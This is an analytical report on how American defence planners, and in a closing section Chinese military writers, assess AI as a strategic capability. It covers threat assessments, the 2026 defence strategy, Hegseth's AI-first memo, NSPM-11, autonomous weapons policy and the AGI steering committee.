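# How military planners assess AI as a strategic capability, and the defences and monitoring it calls for

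## How defence planners assess a capability

In defence planning, a government decides years ahead which wars it might have to fight and what forces it would need. Warships and missiles can take a decade or more to design and build, so planners have to judge what a rival will be able to do long before the rival can do it. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies developed methods for making these judgements about nuclear and chemical weapons, and later extended them to cyber operations. Governments are now applying the same methods to artificial intelligence (AI), though experts disagree about how well they suit it. Most finished assessments are secret, so outsiders rely on published strategies, budgets, official lists, press reports and the writings of people who once did the work.

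### From intelligence to forces

The American process is the best documented. It has six steps, which overlap in practice.

| Step | Question | Who does it in the United States | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat assessment | What can rivals do, and what do they intend? | The intelligence agencies | Continuously, with a public summary each year |
| Net assessment | How do our strengths and weaknesses compare with a rival's over the long run? | Since 1973, chiefly the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment | No fixed cycle |
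| Strategy and posture reviews | Which dangers come first, and what are the forces for? | The White House and the Pentagon | About once in a presidential term |
| Planning scenarios and war games | Would the forces we have, or plan to have, do the job? | Pentagon staffs, the armed services, regional commands, outside institutes | Scenarios at intervals, games all year round |
| Budget | What do we buy, and what do we give up? | The services propose, the Secretary decides, Congress votes the money | Every year, within a five-year plan |
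| Indicators and warning | Is the danger arriving now? | Intelligence watch centres and military commands | Day and night |

Suppose a rival tests an anti-ship missile with twice the range of its old one. To assess the threat, intelligence analysts estimate how many of these missiles the rival can build, how accurate they are and what its leaders want them for. Evidence is much easier to get for the first two than for the third. A missile factory takes years to build and shows up in satellite photographs, but leaders can change their intentions within hours without leaving any evidence.

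A threat assessment covers only one side, while a net assessment compares both. The comparison can make a rival's anti-ship missile seem less dangerous or more so. The missile matters less if the rival's radar crews cannot pass a ship's position to the missile crews in time, or if one's own fleet can learn to fight from farther away.

Officials then rank the dangers in strategy documents. The White House issues a national security strategy, and the Pentagon derives a national defence strategy from it. Posture reviews rank the dangers for particular forces, such as nuclear weapons. The current defence strategy closely follows the White House document of 2025, according to The Cipher Brief's *The 2026 National Defense Strategy*, and puts defending the homeland first and deterring China second. Officials also write these documents to persuade. Tucker (2026), in *Pentagon update on National Defense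 Strategy cites progress, omits key threats*, criticised the update that the Pentagon sent Congress in September 2026 for listing achievements while omitting depleted arsenals.

Planners need more than a ranking of dangers to decide how many ships to buy, so they write scenarios. Each describes a war in a particular place and year, with a set number of days of warning and specified forces on each side. Staffs then run computer models of the fighting and hold war games, in which teams play the opposing governments and commanders, and umpires decide the result of each move. War games are poor at predicting wars but useful for finding choices nobody had considered and plans that would fail early. Players face only what the scenario's writers include, so if no scenario gives the rival a new kind of weapon, no game will reveal a need to defend against it, and the services will have a weak case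 for the money.

Budgets decide which capabilities get built, and an office's rank affects what it gets as well as the strength of its case. An office with no seat in requirements and budget reviews may be right about future needs and still get nothing it asks for. In November 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth raised the standing of the Pentagon's special operations office by giving it a place in the Program Budget Review and on the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, where senior officers weigh what the forces need. According to The Vanguard USA's *Hegseth Elevates Special Ops Chief, Revives OSS Name* (2026), he also told budget planners to treat special operations requests for fiscal years 2028 to 2032 as a top priority.

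Alongside this work, analysts use a method called indicators and warning. They work out what the rival would have to do before an attack, such as moving the missiles out of their depots, cancelling leave or sending blood supplies to field hospitals, and then watch for those signs. They choose the signs in advance because people explain away bad news, and find this harder when they have already agreed what it would look like.

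### The Office of Net Assessment

For most of its history, American net assessment has been the work of one small office, the Office of Net Assessment. Andrew Marshall, its first director, ran it from November 1973 to January 2015. The Department of Defense (2026), in its list of past and present senior officials, describes the director's job as comparing the standing, trends and prospects of American military power with those of other countries to find threats "or opportunities". Net assessors therefore look for weaknesses that the United States might exploit, as well as for a rival's strengths. The office also looked unusually far ahead, 20 to 30 years, on a small budget. Andrew Krepinevich, a former member of the staff, put its size at about a dozen people and its research budget at roughly $20 million in an article carried by CNAS (2025), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington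 research institute.

Marshall came from the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the Air Force, where he had grown dissatisfied with analysts who treated the Soviet Union as a single rational decision-maker. He thought of it as a collection of large organisations whose habits, budgets and rivalries largely determined what weapons the country built and how well it used them. He therefore took an interest in how institutions adapt, which an inventory of equipment does not show. A count of tanks in May 1940 would have favoured France and Britain over Germany, but Germany won in large part because its army had grouped its tanks into divisions, given them radios and trained them to work with aircraft.

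The same thinking appears in current military writing on AI. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026), an article in the American military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, cites Marshall as a forerunner and takes an example from British air defence in the Second World War. That defence depended on radar and on the rules and reporting lines that grew up around it. One simple rule for plotting a fighter's course towards incoming bombers raised the interception rate to about 90 per cent when controllers knew the bombers' altitude. The article's modern example is a Ukrainian drone. Its operator steers it by radio until it nears Russian jamming, then software takes over and locks onto the target in the camera's picture. More expensive weapons have had this technique since the 1970s, but the Ukrainians put it on cheap drones and reorganised the attack around it.

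Grossman and Goldman conclude from cases like these that armed forces racing to deploy AI are competing over the wrong thing, because an adequate model that reaches the troops is worth more than the most advanced one stuck in a laboratory. They say military AI often gets stuck because one unit builds the computing infrastructure, a second builds the model and a third is supposed to use it. Their argument is persuasive for narrow jobs such as steering a drone, but less so for jobs that only the best models can do, and much of the dispute about AI's strategic importance concerns jobs of that kind.

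On 13 March 2025 Hegseth ordered the office closed. Its civilian staff were to move to other Pentagon posts, and its officers were to return to their services. But Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the same memorandum asked for a plan within 30 days to rebuild the office in line with his priorities. The Pentagon's statement, which Small Wars Journal (2025) reprinted, also announced both the closure and the rebuilding. The official reason was to concentrate on the most pressing challenges. Analysts at RSIS (2025), the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, thought the motive was at least partly political. The day after the order, a Pentagon account on X accused the office of a part in the "Russian collusion hoax". The analysts also expected the closure to turn the Pentagon towards short-term aims. Krepinevich, who is not neutral because he used to work there, defended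 the office as a source of contrarian analysis that had foreseen China's military challenge decades early.

The Washington Post reported on 24 October 2025 that Hegseth had restored the Office of Net Assessment at a lower rank, and its budget is smaller than before. The official list of August 2026 still has the directorship among "former and disestablished positions" and includes no director after James Baker, who held the post until the day of the closure. The two records are compatible, because the list covers only senior posts and that part of it includes posts that have merely lost rank, so a smaller office under a more junior head would not appear. The office therefore probably exists in reduced form. The public record does not show what it now studies or whether that includes AI.

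Another Pentagon official now has to answer a question that sounds much like Marshall's. In January 2026 Hegseth made Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, the Pentagon's sole chief technology officer and asked him to advise whether the United States is gaining an advantage in the global technology competition, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Realigns Innovation Offices*. In a speech in Texas covered by Breaking Defense, Hegseth said he expected to hear from Michael face to face every day "whether we are gaining or losing". Marshall's comparisons, by contrast, looked across 20 years. Michael also leads the American effort he is to judge, which Marshall did not.

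### What makes a capability strategic

In this report, a strategic capability is one that can change the outcome of a war, or whether one is fought, and not only the outcome of a battle. Officials use the word "strategic" more loosely. In the Cold War it was often shorthand for long-range nuclear weapons. Today the Pentagon has a Strategic Capabilities Office, whose work, according to MeriTalk, includes prototyping near-term technologies and unconventional uses of existing systems to create "strategic effects", a phrase that could cover many things.

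Nuclear missiles easily qualify as a strategic capability. A few dozen can destroy a country's main cities, so a government that expects to be hit with them in return has a strong reason not to start a war. Preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it would gain is called deterrence.

A better rifle does not normally meet the definition of a strategic capability. It wins firefights, but the other side copies it or finds cover, and no government goes to war or stays at peace because of it. In 1866, however, Prussian infantry had breech-loading rifles that fired several times as fast as the Austrians' muzzle-loaders, and historians count this among the reasons why Austria lost in seven weeks. Because the definition is based on effects, which depend on the opponent, an ordinary weapon can meet it when it is far better than the opponent's, one army has it throughout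 its ranks and the other has no time to catch up.

The third case is harder to assess. In the spring of 2026 Mythos, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, found critical software flaws that had gone unnoticed for years and that attackers could use to break into computer systems. Whether this makes the model a strategic capability depends first on which systems they could break into. Breaking into a retailer's payroll would not affect a war, but breaking into a mobilising country's power grid or a government's nuclear command and control might. Nuclear command and control is the people, sensors, networks and procedures through which a government receives warning of a nuclear attack and orders or withholds its own weapons. The model's strategic value also depends on who else can find the flaws. Grossman and Goldman point out that smaller, specialised models found some of the same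 ones, which suggests that Mythos's lead may be short, though the flaws that only the strongest model finds could be the ones that matter. Defenders can also use the model to find and repair flaws in their software before anyone attacks it.

Such a model may be strategic, but an analyst cannot determine this by inspecting the model alone. An analyst can classify a missile from a photograph, but classifying the model requires knowing the state of the rival's networks, how fast the rival's engineers repair them and what other models are available. The developers of a general-purpose model may not have intended to build a weapon, and the next version may be capable enough to change the classification.

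### The vocabulary of AI, and an official change of name

In AI, a model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. During training, computers repeatedly adjust the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit the data. Large language models, which chatbots are built on, learn this way from enormous quantities of text. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

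A model's weights are the numbers it has learned, and anyone who copies them has the model. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Whoever copies the weights also avoids the most expensive part of the work. Grossman and Goldman explain that the first stage of training a large model requires very large computing facilities, while adapting the finished model to a particular task requires far less computing.

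Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI. It is measured in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP, short for floating-point operations). Language models improve as their developers make them larger and train them on more and better data, an observed pattern known as the scaling laws. Both steps use compute, which is why it matters to planners.

Two further terms describe what AI may become. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them in that work. Definitions of AGI vary widely, so a forecast of AGI means little unless the forecaster says which definition applies.

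Since the autumn of 2026 the last of these words has had a competing meaning. On 29 September the White House presented an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the AI industry (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The order, number 14434, directed the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI. In October the State Department extended the change to emails, speeches, websites and official titles (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders staff to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). On 13 November the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office, with no change to its programmes, contracts or partnerships.

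The Marine Corps told its personnel in October that the new term, SI, covers the same technologies as the legal definition of AI, and that the rules on security, privacy, purchasing and responsible use have not changed, according to The Vanguard USA (2026), which relays this from Military.com. The same outlet reports that the Navy has asked for "Super Intelligence" concepts for arranging the systems inside its next attack submarine. This is a difficult design problem, but solving it does not require a machine that surpasses all human thought.

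An American document with "SI" in its title may therefore concern drone cameras, logistics software or submarine layouts, and have nothing to do with superintelligence in the researchers' sense. The word appears much more often in official papers after September 2026, but this doesn't show that planners have begun to take the prospect of superintelligence more seriously. An official who wants to discuss AI that far exceeds human ability now has to describe it another way.

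## The American official view: AI as a capability to field first

American officials write about AI mainly as something their forces must have before China's do. They also warn about it, but more briefly. Their view is visible in the planning steps described above, from the annual threat assessment through the defence strategy to the orders that move money and people.

### AI in the annual threat assessments

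The U.S. intelligence agencies put AI in a different place in each of their last three public threat assessments. The *2024 Intelligence Community Annual Threat Assessment* covers it under "Disruptive Technology". The agencies expected AI to have very large economic effects and listed deepfakes, AI-generated computer viruses and new chemical weapons among its possible unintended consequences. Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons had a separate section, with a heading for each.

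The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025) sorts threats by the groups and states behind them, starting with drug traffickers, and has no section on AI. It mentions AI mostly in connection with China. It judges that China almost certainly has a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030, and that the Chinese military probably plans to use large language models to create fake news, impersonate people and help attack networks.

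The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) again treated AI as a separate subject, with a heading under "Technological Challenges" next to quantum computing. It covered cyber attacks and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in a different chapter.

| Edition | Where AI appears | How the analysts treat it | Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Under "Disruptive Technology" | A driver of economic change that might also produce new weapons | A section of their own | Criminal attacks come under organised crime |
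| 2025 | Under China's technology and influence efforts | A rival's tool | A heading in China's chapter | A heading in China's chapter |
| 2026 | A heading under "Technological Challenges" | A field of competition and a tool for every military | A heading under "Diverse Threat Vectors", and a top concern for the homeland | A heading under "Diverse Threat Vectors" |

The title of Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) overstates the change. AI is not among the agencies' top concerns for the homeland, which are organised crime, drug trafficking, migration, Islamist terrorism, competition among major powers, and weapons of mass destruction. The article's description of AI as a "major subtheme" is closer to the report's text, and the article also notes that the agencies dropped disinformation. They dropped other warnings too. The AI pages no longer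 mention new chemical weapons, and the cyber pages do not mention AI. The agencies used information up to 14 March 2026, which was probably too early to cover the software flaws that Mythos found that spring.

Most of the material on AI in the 2026 edition concerns competitive advantage. The analysts wrote that armed forces had used AI in recent conflicts to choose targets and speed up decisions, that leading the field gives the United States a first-mover advantage, and that China is the most capable competitor. They added that people must keep control of the machines, and that engineers should reduce the risks of autonomous AI before it is widely deployed.

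The agencies expect the number of missiles that can threaten the American homeland to grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. They gave no comparable figure for AI, such as how many advanced chips China has or how many months its best models lag behind American ones. Missiles are easier to count, and the classified version may include more detail. But a member of Congress who relied on the public text would learn that China is trying to catch up and could not tell whether it is succeeding.

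The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency has treated technology as a driver of other dangers. Its *2025 Annual Threat Assessment* (2025) opens with a section called "National Security Threats Expanding Fueled by Advanced Technology".

### AI in the National Defense Strategy

The Pentagon released its current strategy on 23 January 2026. HSToday's *Department of War Releases 2026 National Defense Strategy* lists its priorities: defending the homeland, deterring China, getting allies to carry more of the burden and rebuilding the defence industry. Homeland defence includes nuclear forces, cyber defences, missile defence and protection against drones. AI comes under the defence industry. A summary by GovWhitePapers, a site for government contractors, lists AI among the new technologies that the Pentagon wants industry to adopt as it expands production.

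So the strategy treats nuclear weapons as both a danger and a protection, and AI as a means of producing more. This reading calls for some caution because the public strategy is only an unclassified summary of a classified document, according to KCSI's *The 2026 U.S. National Defense Strategy*. A writer in The National Interest (2026) also found the strategy's analysis less sharp and less strategically sound than that in the March threat assessment.

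According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), an expert at the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, raised a different problem. The strategy ranks threats by importance but still implies that the United States can deal with all of them at once. A ranking helps planners only if they can use it to decide what to give up, and they would need to decide that before moving money from ships or missiles into AI.

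### Hegseth's AI memo of January 2026

The detailed instructions on AI are in a six-page strategy memo that Hegseth had signed two weeks earlier, on 9 January, and that went to all the department's senior leaders and commanders (Department of War, 2026). In it, he told the whole department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and started seven "Pace-Setting Projects". Several involve AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps with little supervision.

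| Project | Field | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | Elite units and technology companies try out ways of fighting with AI and against it |
| Agent Network | Warfighting | AI agents help commanders, from planning a campaign to striking a target |
| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Better simulations, to stay ahead of enemies who use AI |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turning technical intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years |
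| Project Grant | Intelligence | Replacing fixed deterrent postures with changing pressure whose results can be read |
| GenAI.mil | Administration | Leading AI models for all three million military and civilian staff |
| Enterprise Agents | Administration | AI agents for office work |

Project Grant is the only one of the seven projects that deals directly with deterrence, and Hegseth gave it a single sentence. "Dynamic pressure" might mean moving forces around and using AI to analyse how a rival reacts. If so, the project's value would depend on interpreting those reactions correctly, and a rival who knew of the method could fake them.

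Hegseth measures success mostly by speed. He wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for buying them. Each project had six months to produce a first demonstration by its intended users, and its leaders report progress every month. The Pentagon's central AI office, since renamed the Super Intelligence Office, records how quickly systems reach the forces, how much people use them and how they affect missions. Future funding for projects depends largely on these figures. A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in law. Exercises that make no serious use of AI may lose funding.

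Almost all of these measures describe the Pentagon's own activity, and none compares American forces with Chinese ones. Meeting or missing the targets would therefore not show whether the United States was gaining on China. Emil Michael, who is supposed to tell Hegseth whether the country is gaining or losing, would also need information about Chinese forces. Usage figures are also easy to inflate, because staff who know their superiors are counting can use AI for work that does not need it.

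### The argument for speed

In his memo, Hegseth gives an argument along with his instructions. He argues that AI will transform war within ten years and that the United States is in a race because its rivals are pursuing AI too. He also argues that American companies make the best models and that the Pentagon's own procedures are mainly what keep them from the troops. In these conditions, he wrote, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Each step of the argument is open to objection, and some of the objections come from other parts of the US government.

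Hegseth expects AI to "re-define the character of military affairs over the next decade". Two months later, the U.S. intelligence agencies wrote that the fundamental principles of warfare are unchanged and that armies will probably mix proven methods with new ones. The two statements are compatible, since the character of war can change while its principles do not, but they imply different budgets. The agencies noted that a long war quickly uses up expensive weapons, and that some combatants make up for simple weapons by building them in great numbers. A planner persuaded by this would prioritise shells and cheap drones over some kinds of software.

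Supporters of speed say that whoever moves first gains an advantage. The size of that advantage depends on how long others need to catch up. In Ukraine, according to the threat assessment, both sides have devised new measures and countermeasures within weeks. Hegseth's answer is for American forces to update their systems "faster than the enemy can adapt", rather than rely on a single lasting lead. If every advantage is brief, the side that learns fastest will have more of them. This reasoning is convincing for drones, which units can modify between one attack and the next. It is less convincing for a system that warns of nuclear attack, because operators need to know exactly how the software behaves and frequent changes would make that harder.

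A good deal of evidence supports the complaint about procedure, including Grossman and Goldman's account of models stuck between the units that build them and the units that need them. But Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes testing and certification along with slow contracts and hiring. Testing shows a commander that software trained to recognise tanks in a desert fails to recognise them in snow. Without the test, the unit gets the software sooner but discovers the failure in battle. Hegseth would reply that soldiers can try systems in the field and report faults within days. That works for a program that drafts supply orders, because its mistakes are frequent, visible and minor, but it works badly for a weapon that seldom fires in peacetime, because soldiers have few chances to find its faults before a war.

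In AI research, alignment means how far a system pursues what its makers and users intend. Hegseth did not define the word, and elsewhere in the memo he used "aligned" to mean agreeing with a policy. He more likely meant the research sense here, because he contrasts alignment with the speed of fielding AI. If so, he has a reasonable point. A force that waited for perfect alignment would never field anything, since no weapon or soldier is perfectly reliable.

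But Hegseth gave no figures to show that one risk outweighs another, and he applied the claim to all seven projects at once. An agent that misreads a commander's orders about targets carries more risk than a chatbot that misreads a travel form, so the balance could favour caution for the agent and speed for the chatbot. Speed and alignment also do not always compete, because a commander gains nothing from an agent that pursues something other than what he ordered. The intelligence agencies would also order the steps differently, reducing the risks of autonomy before deploying AI broadly.

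Much of this disagreement depends on whether mistakes can be corrected. If misaligned systems fail in small ways that users notice, an organisation that fields them early will improve them sooner, and Hegseth is right. But fast updates do not help after a failure that cannot be undone, such as a strike on the wrong ship that starts a war. The memo sorts projects by speed and impact, whereas a department that took such failures seriously would sort them by the worst thing each could do.

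Hegseth also argued that suppliers should not limit how the armed forces use AI. He ordered officials to put the words "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services within 180 days. The case for the clause is that a company that sells aircraft does not choose their missions, and elected governments answer to voters in a way that companies do not. Early in 2026, the policy led to a public dispute with Anthropic, which refused to drop two limits on its models, one against mass surveillance of Americans and one against fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. The case against the clause is that most of the relevant law was written before such systems existed, so a use can be lawful simply because legislators never considered it. Developers may also know better than their customers where a model is unreliable.

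### The presidential memorandum and autonomous weapons

On 5 June 2026 President Trump extended the policy of speed to the intelligence agencies and every other body that does national security work. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced a Biden-era memorandum on the same subject. It has four "pillars":

- **Adoption:** agencies are to make the best models widely available to their staff without delay.
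- **Adaptation:** they should use commercial or open-source AI from several suppliers where they can, and build their own where security or the mission requires it.
- **Assurance:** systems must be reliable and controllable, and no company or adversary may be able to switch them off or materially change them without the government's knowledge and approval.
- **Accountability:** commanders and agency heads remain responsible, and agencies may not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance.

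The rule about switching systems off would prevent a supplier from enforcing its own limits during an operation. Trump also told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, with exceptions of up to a year where national security requires them. He named no company, but after the dispute with Anthropic, suppliers would have understood this as a warning.

NSPM-11 is more careful about testing than Hegseth's memo. Trump asked for rigorous evaluation, standard test methods within 120 days and, if Congress provides the money, a test range for national security uses of AI. NSPM-11's definition of controllability is weaker than the word suggests. A system counts as controllable if people can monitor its operation and results and "take corrective action as needed". That is enough for a logistics program, but a weapon may do harm that can't be corrected afterwards.

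Opinions of the memorandum were divided. *Speed Over Caution* (2026), in Small Wars Journal, describes it as a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, dismissed the memorandum's assurances about constitutional rights as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* is a favourable account written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that usually argues for more regulation of AI.

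The critics' strongest evidence is that Trump rescinded both Biden's memorandum and its "associated guidance", which had included a list of forbidden uses of AI. Among other things, the list prohibited removing people from the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The public text of NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons. That omission does not by itself authorise removing people from these decisions, and a classified annex may cover this, but outsiders can no longer read the rule in the published policy.

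Trump also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomous weapons. The directive dates from 2012, and the Pentagon last revised it in 2023. It does not ban weapons that select and attack targets on their own, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also review certain weapons before development and again before use. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) says the update could radically change the American approach.

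Trump's instruction calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities" but does not repeat the phrase about human judgement. An updated directive could keep the old standard and add the new one, or it could let a commander satisfy the rules by authorising a mission, after which the weapon would choose its targets without further human judgement. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline. It must now review the directive every year, so its decision may not last long.

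Congress had already included a policy on waivers from the rules for autonomous weapons in the defence act for fiscal year 2026. LawAI, a research institute on AI law, counts the policy among the act's notable parts.

### Who has to assess rivals' AI

In one paragraph of NSPM-11, Trump told the Director of National Intelligence to give priority to collecting and analysing information about foreign AI that threatens the United States, from chips and data centres to models, their uses and the policies that govern them. The State Department is to work out how to share the findings with allies. This work could eventually fill some of the gaps in the public threat assessment. But the order covers only foreign AI, and a net assessment would also have to cover American capabilities.

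Congress came closer to asking for one. Section 1535 of the 2026 defence act ordered the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The idea goes back to the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), a bill Senator Mike Rounds introduced in July 2025, which had the same deadline but called the body the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. The compromise version that DefenseScoop (2025) reported in December used the more general name. Many of the act's other AI provisions deal with existing systems, as a writer in the national security law publication Lawfare observed. The two sections just before section 1535 cover standards for AI models and isolated computing environments for experiments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

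The committee's members are unusually senior. Under the U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair it. The other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services and the National Guard Bureau, the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and finance, and the head of the central AI office. These officials also shape the budget, so they could fund whatever they conclude is necessary. An outside panel of scientists might know more about AI, but it would have to persuade these officials to fund its recommendations.

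Their duties under the act include:

- drawing up a policy for AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that approach or reach AGI;
- forecasting how the technologies that could lead to AGI will develop over several time horizons;
- assessing where adversaries are heading with AI, including any pursuit of AGI;
- studying how advanced AI in military networks would affect commanders, and how people could override it;
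- analysing the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI, and proposing ways to counter it.

Together these cover most of what a net assessment of AI would need, but no clause requires the committee to compare the two sides and judge which is ahead or where each is weak. Congress also did not define AGI. The members could adopt a definition so demanding that no adversary seems near it, or one so loose that current models qualify, and their forecast would change accordingly.

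The committee's membership also creates a conflict of interest. The Deputy Secretary and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, receive the monthly progress reports on Hegseth's seven projects, and the head of the AI office writes the measures of speed. On the committee, these same officials must decide whether the Pentagon is adopting advanced AI too fast. They know the programmes better than anyone, but a finding that the risks are serious would count against their work.

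The committee must meet at least once every three months, and the Deputy Secretary must report its findings to Congress by 31 January 2027. It is unclear whether Hegseth formed the committee by the April deadline or whether it has met. The act does not require it to announce its meetings, so a lack of announcements would be weak evidence that it is idle. The report will be better evidence, because the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. The committee's legal basis expires at the end of 2027, so it will have 11 months after the report's deadline to act on its findings.

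### The Super Intelligence Office and Autonomous Warfare Command

In the autumn of 2026, Hegseth renamed or announced two organisations whose names suggest a wider role than they have. The Super Intelligence Office, directed by Cameron Stanley, still runs the programmes it ran as the central AI office. The best known is the Maven Smart System, software built by Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources and helps commanders follow and direct a battle.

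The office has published less about itself since it was renamed. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported that its website now lists only two officials, Stanley and his deputy, and that Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who runs Maven. An anonymous source told her that several senior posts were empty. New offices often go through a period like this, but Maven is already in wide military use. A former military official warned her that without transparency, people could misuse AI in ways that create security problems at home and abroad.

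The office's known work is developing, buying and fielding AI, and its public description includes no duty to assess what rivals have. A June 2026 amendment from a member of the House, apparently meant for the defence act for fiscal year 2027, would also have the head of the office prepare the Pentagon for the national security implications of AGI (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It is unclear whether the House adopted it. If it becomes law, work on AGI would have a permanent place in the Pentagon after the steering committee expires, though in an office judged on how fast it fields AI.

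Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026 as a single headquarters, led by a four-star officer, that would bring together the services' scattered drone programmes. Owen West, a former Marine and energy trader, leads Project Agincourt, the team that has a year to build it. According to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, the team plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command working at a basic level by 1 October. The new command needs legislation, but West and his deputy wrote that if Congress does not pass it, the secretary can delegate his existing powers.

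The command's approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned systems and to win "the cost exchange", which means spending less on each attack or defence than the enemy must spend in reply. To do that, the command needs good information about enemy drones, including how far AI controls their flight and aiming. The mission statement does not make the command responsible for producing that information, so the commander will depend on the intelligence agencies, whose latest public assessment gives no figures for any rival's AI.

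## How China, Russia and NATO members place AI in their planning

China, Russia and the larger European powers also treat AI mainly as something their own forces need, but they differ in what they expect it to do and in how much they publish. Four questions help compare their plans. Do planners treat AI as a weapon, as an enabler that helps weapons and staffs work better, or as a field in which states compete? Who assesses it? Do they plan for AGI? Which defences or monitoring do they say they need?

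### Intelligentized warfare in Chinese military writing

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, divides its modernisation into mechanisation, informatisation and "intelligentization". *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, describes each stage as the basis for the next. Mechanisation gives the PLA modern weapons in large numbers. Informatisation connects those weapons and collects data from them. This produces more data than officers can read, so in intelligentization AI sorts the data, automates some of the weapons and speeds up decisions. For anti-ship missiles, for example, the first stage would supply the launchers and the second would link them to satellites and radars. The third would add software that identifies an aircraft carrier among fishing boats and proposes which launcher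 should fire.

In practice the stages overlap. China's five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 required the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to speed up all three together, according to *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. President Xi Jinping wants a "world-class" military by mid-century, which the PLA takes to mean one that matches or surpasses the American forces.

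Mayer (2025) argues in *Codifying intelligentized warfare* that the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from China's National Defense University, made intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future war. PLA writers commonly define it as integrated war on land, at sea, in the air, in space, in networks and in people's minds, fought with intelligent weapons and matching methods. This definition does not specify what makes a weapon intelligent. CSET found that the PLA has issued no official guidance on the concept and deliberately keeps its definitions vague. The textbook is good evidence of what Chinese officers learn but weaker evidence of what the PLA has decided to build.

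Wang and colleagues at RAND reviewed more than 100 articles, published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 journals and the military press, to find out what PLA researchers work on. Most of the articles concern the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the damage. The writers want AI to shorten each step, combine information from different services and coordinate groups of unmanned machines. Logistics is the second most common topic, and the team found reports from units in several regions that already use AI for it. For faster decisions and cooperating machines, they found only concepts, with no concrete applications or published results.

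Chinese writers also see AI as a field of competition. Xi has told the armed forces to develop "new quality combat power" faster, which officers explain partly in terms of AI and big data. Fu Wanjuan, a professor at the National University of Defense Technology, wrote of creating a "generational gap" with the forces of developed countries. On this view, AI gives China a rare chance to overtake the United States rather than follow it from one generation of weapons to the next.

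### The risks that PLA writers discuss, and those they mostly leave out

PLA writers do not expect AI to remove the fog of war. Some warn that AI will only change the fog, since an enemy can feed the software false signals, maps and videos. Others worry that language models will invent answers, or that commanders will end up in "information cocoons", seeing only the explanations the system has selected. Researchers complain that they lack real data, especially from under water and from complex air combat.

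They also worry about the people who will use the systems. The PLA has long criticised its officers for "five incapables", meaning that some cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make their own decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. AI that proposes options might compensate for these weaknesses. But an officer who judges situations badly will also find it hard to notice when the software's assessment is wrong, so several PLA authors call for more training.

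The defensive needs they name are mostly technical. Army researchers have devised a way to rate how vulnerable the PLA's AI systems are, and others study hidden backdoors, malicious code and attacks on the computing centres and power plants that AI depends on. They also watch the United States, and one group argued that autonomous weapons would make it easier for a "hegemonic country" to intervene abroad because fewer of its own soldiers would be at risk.

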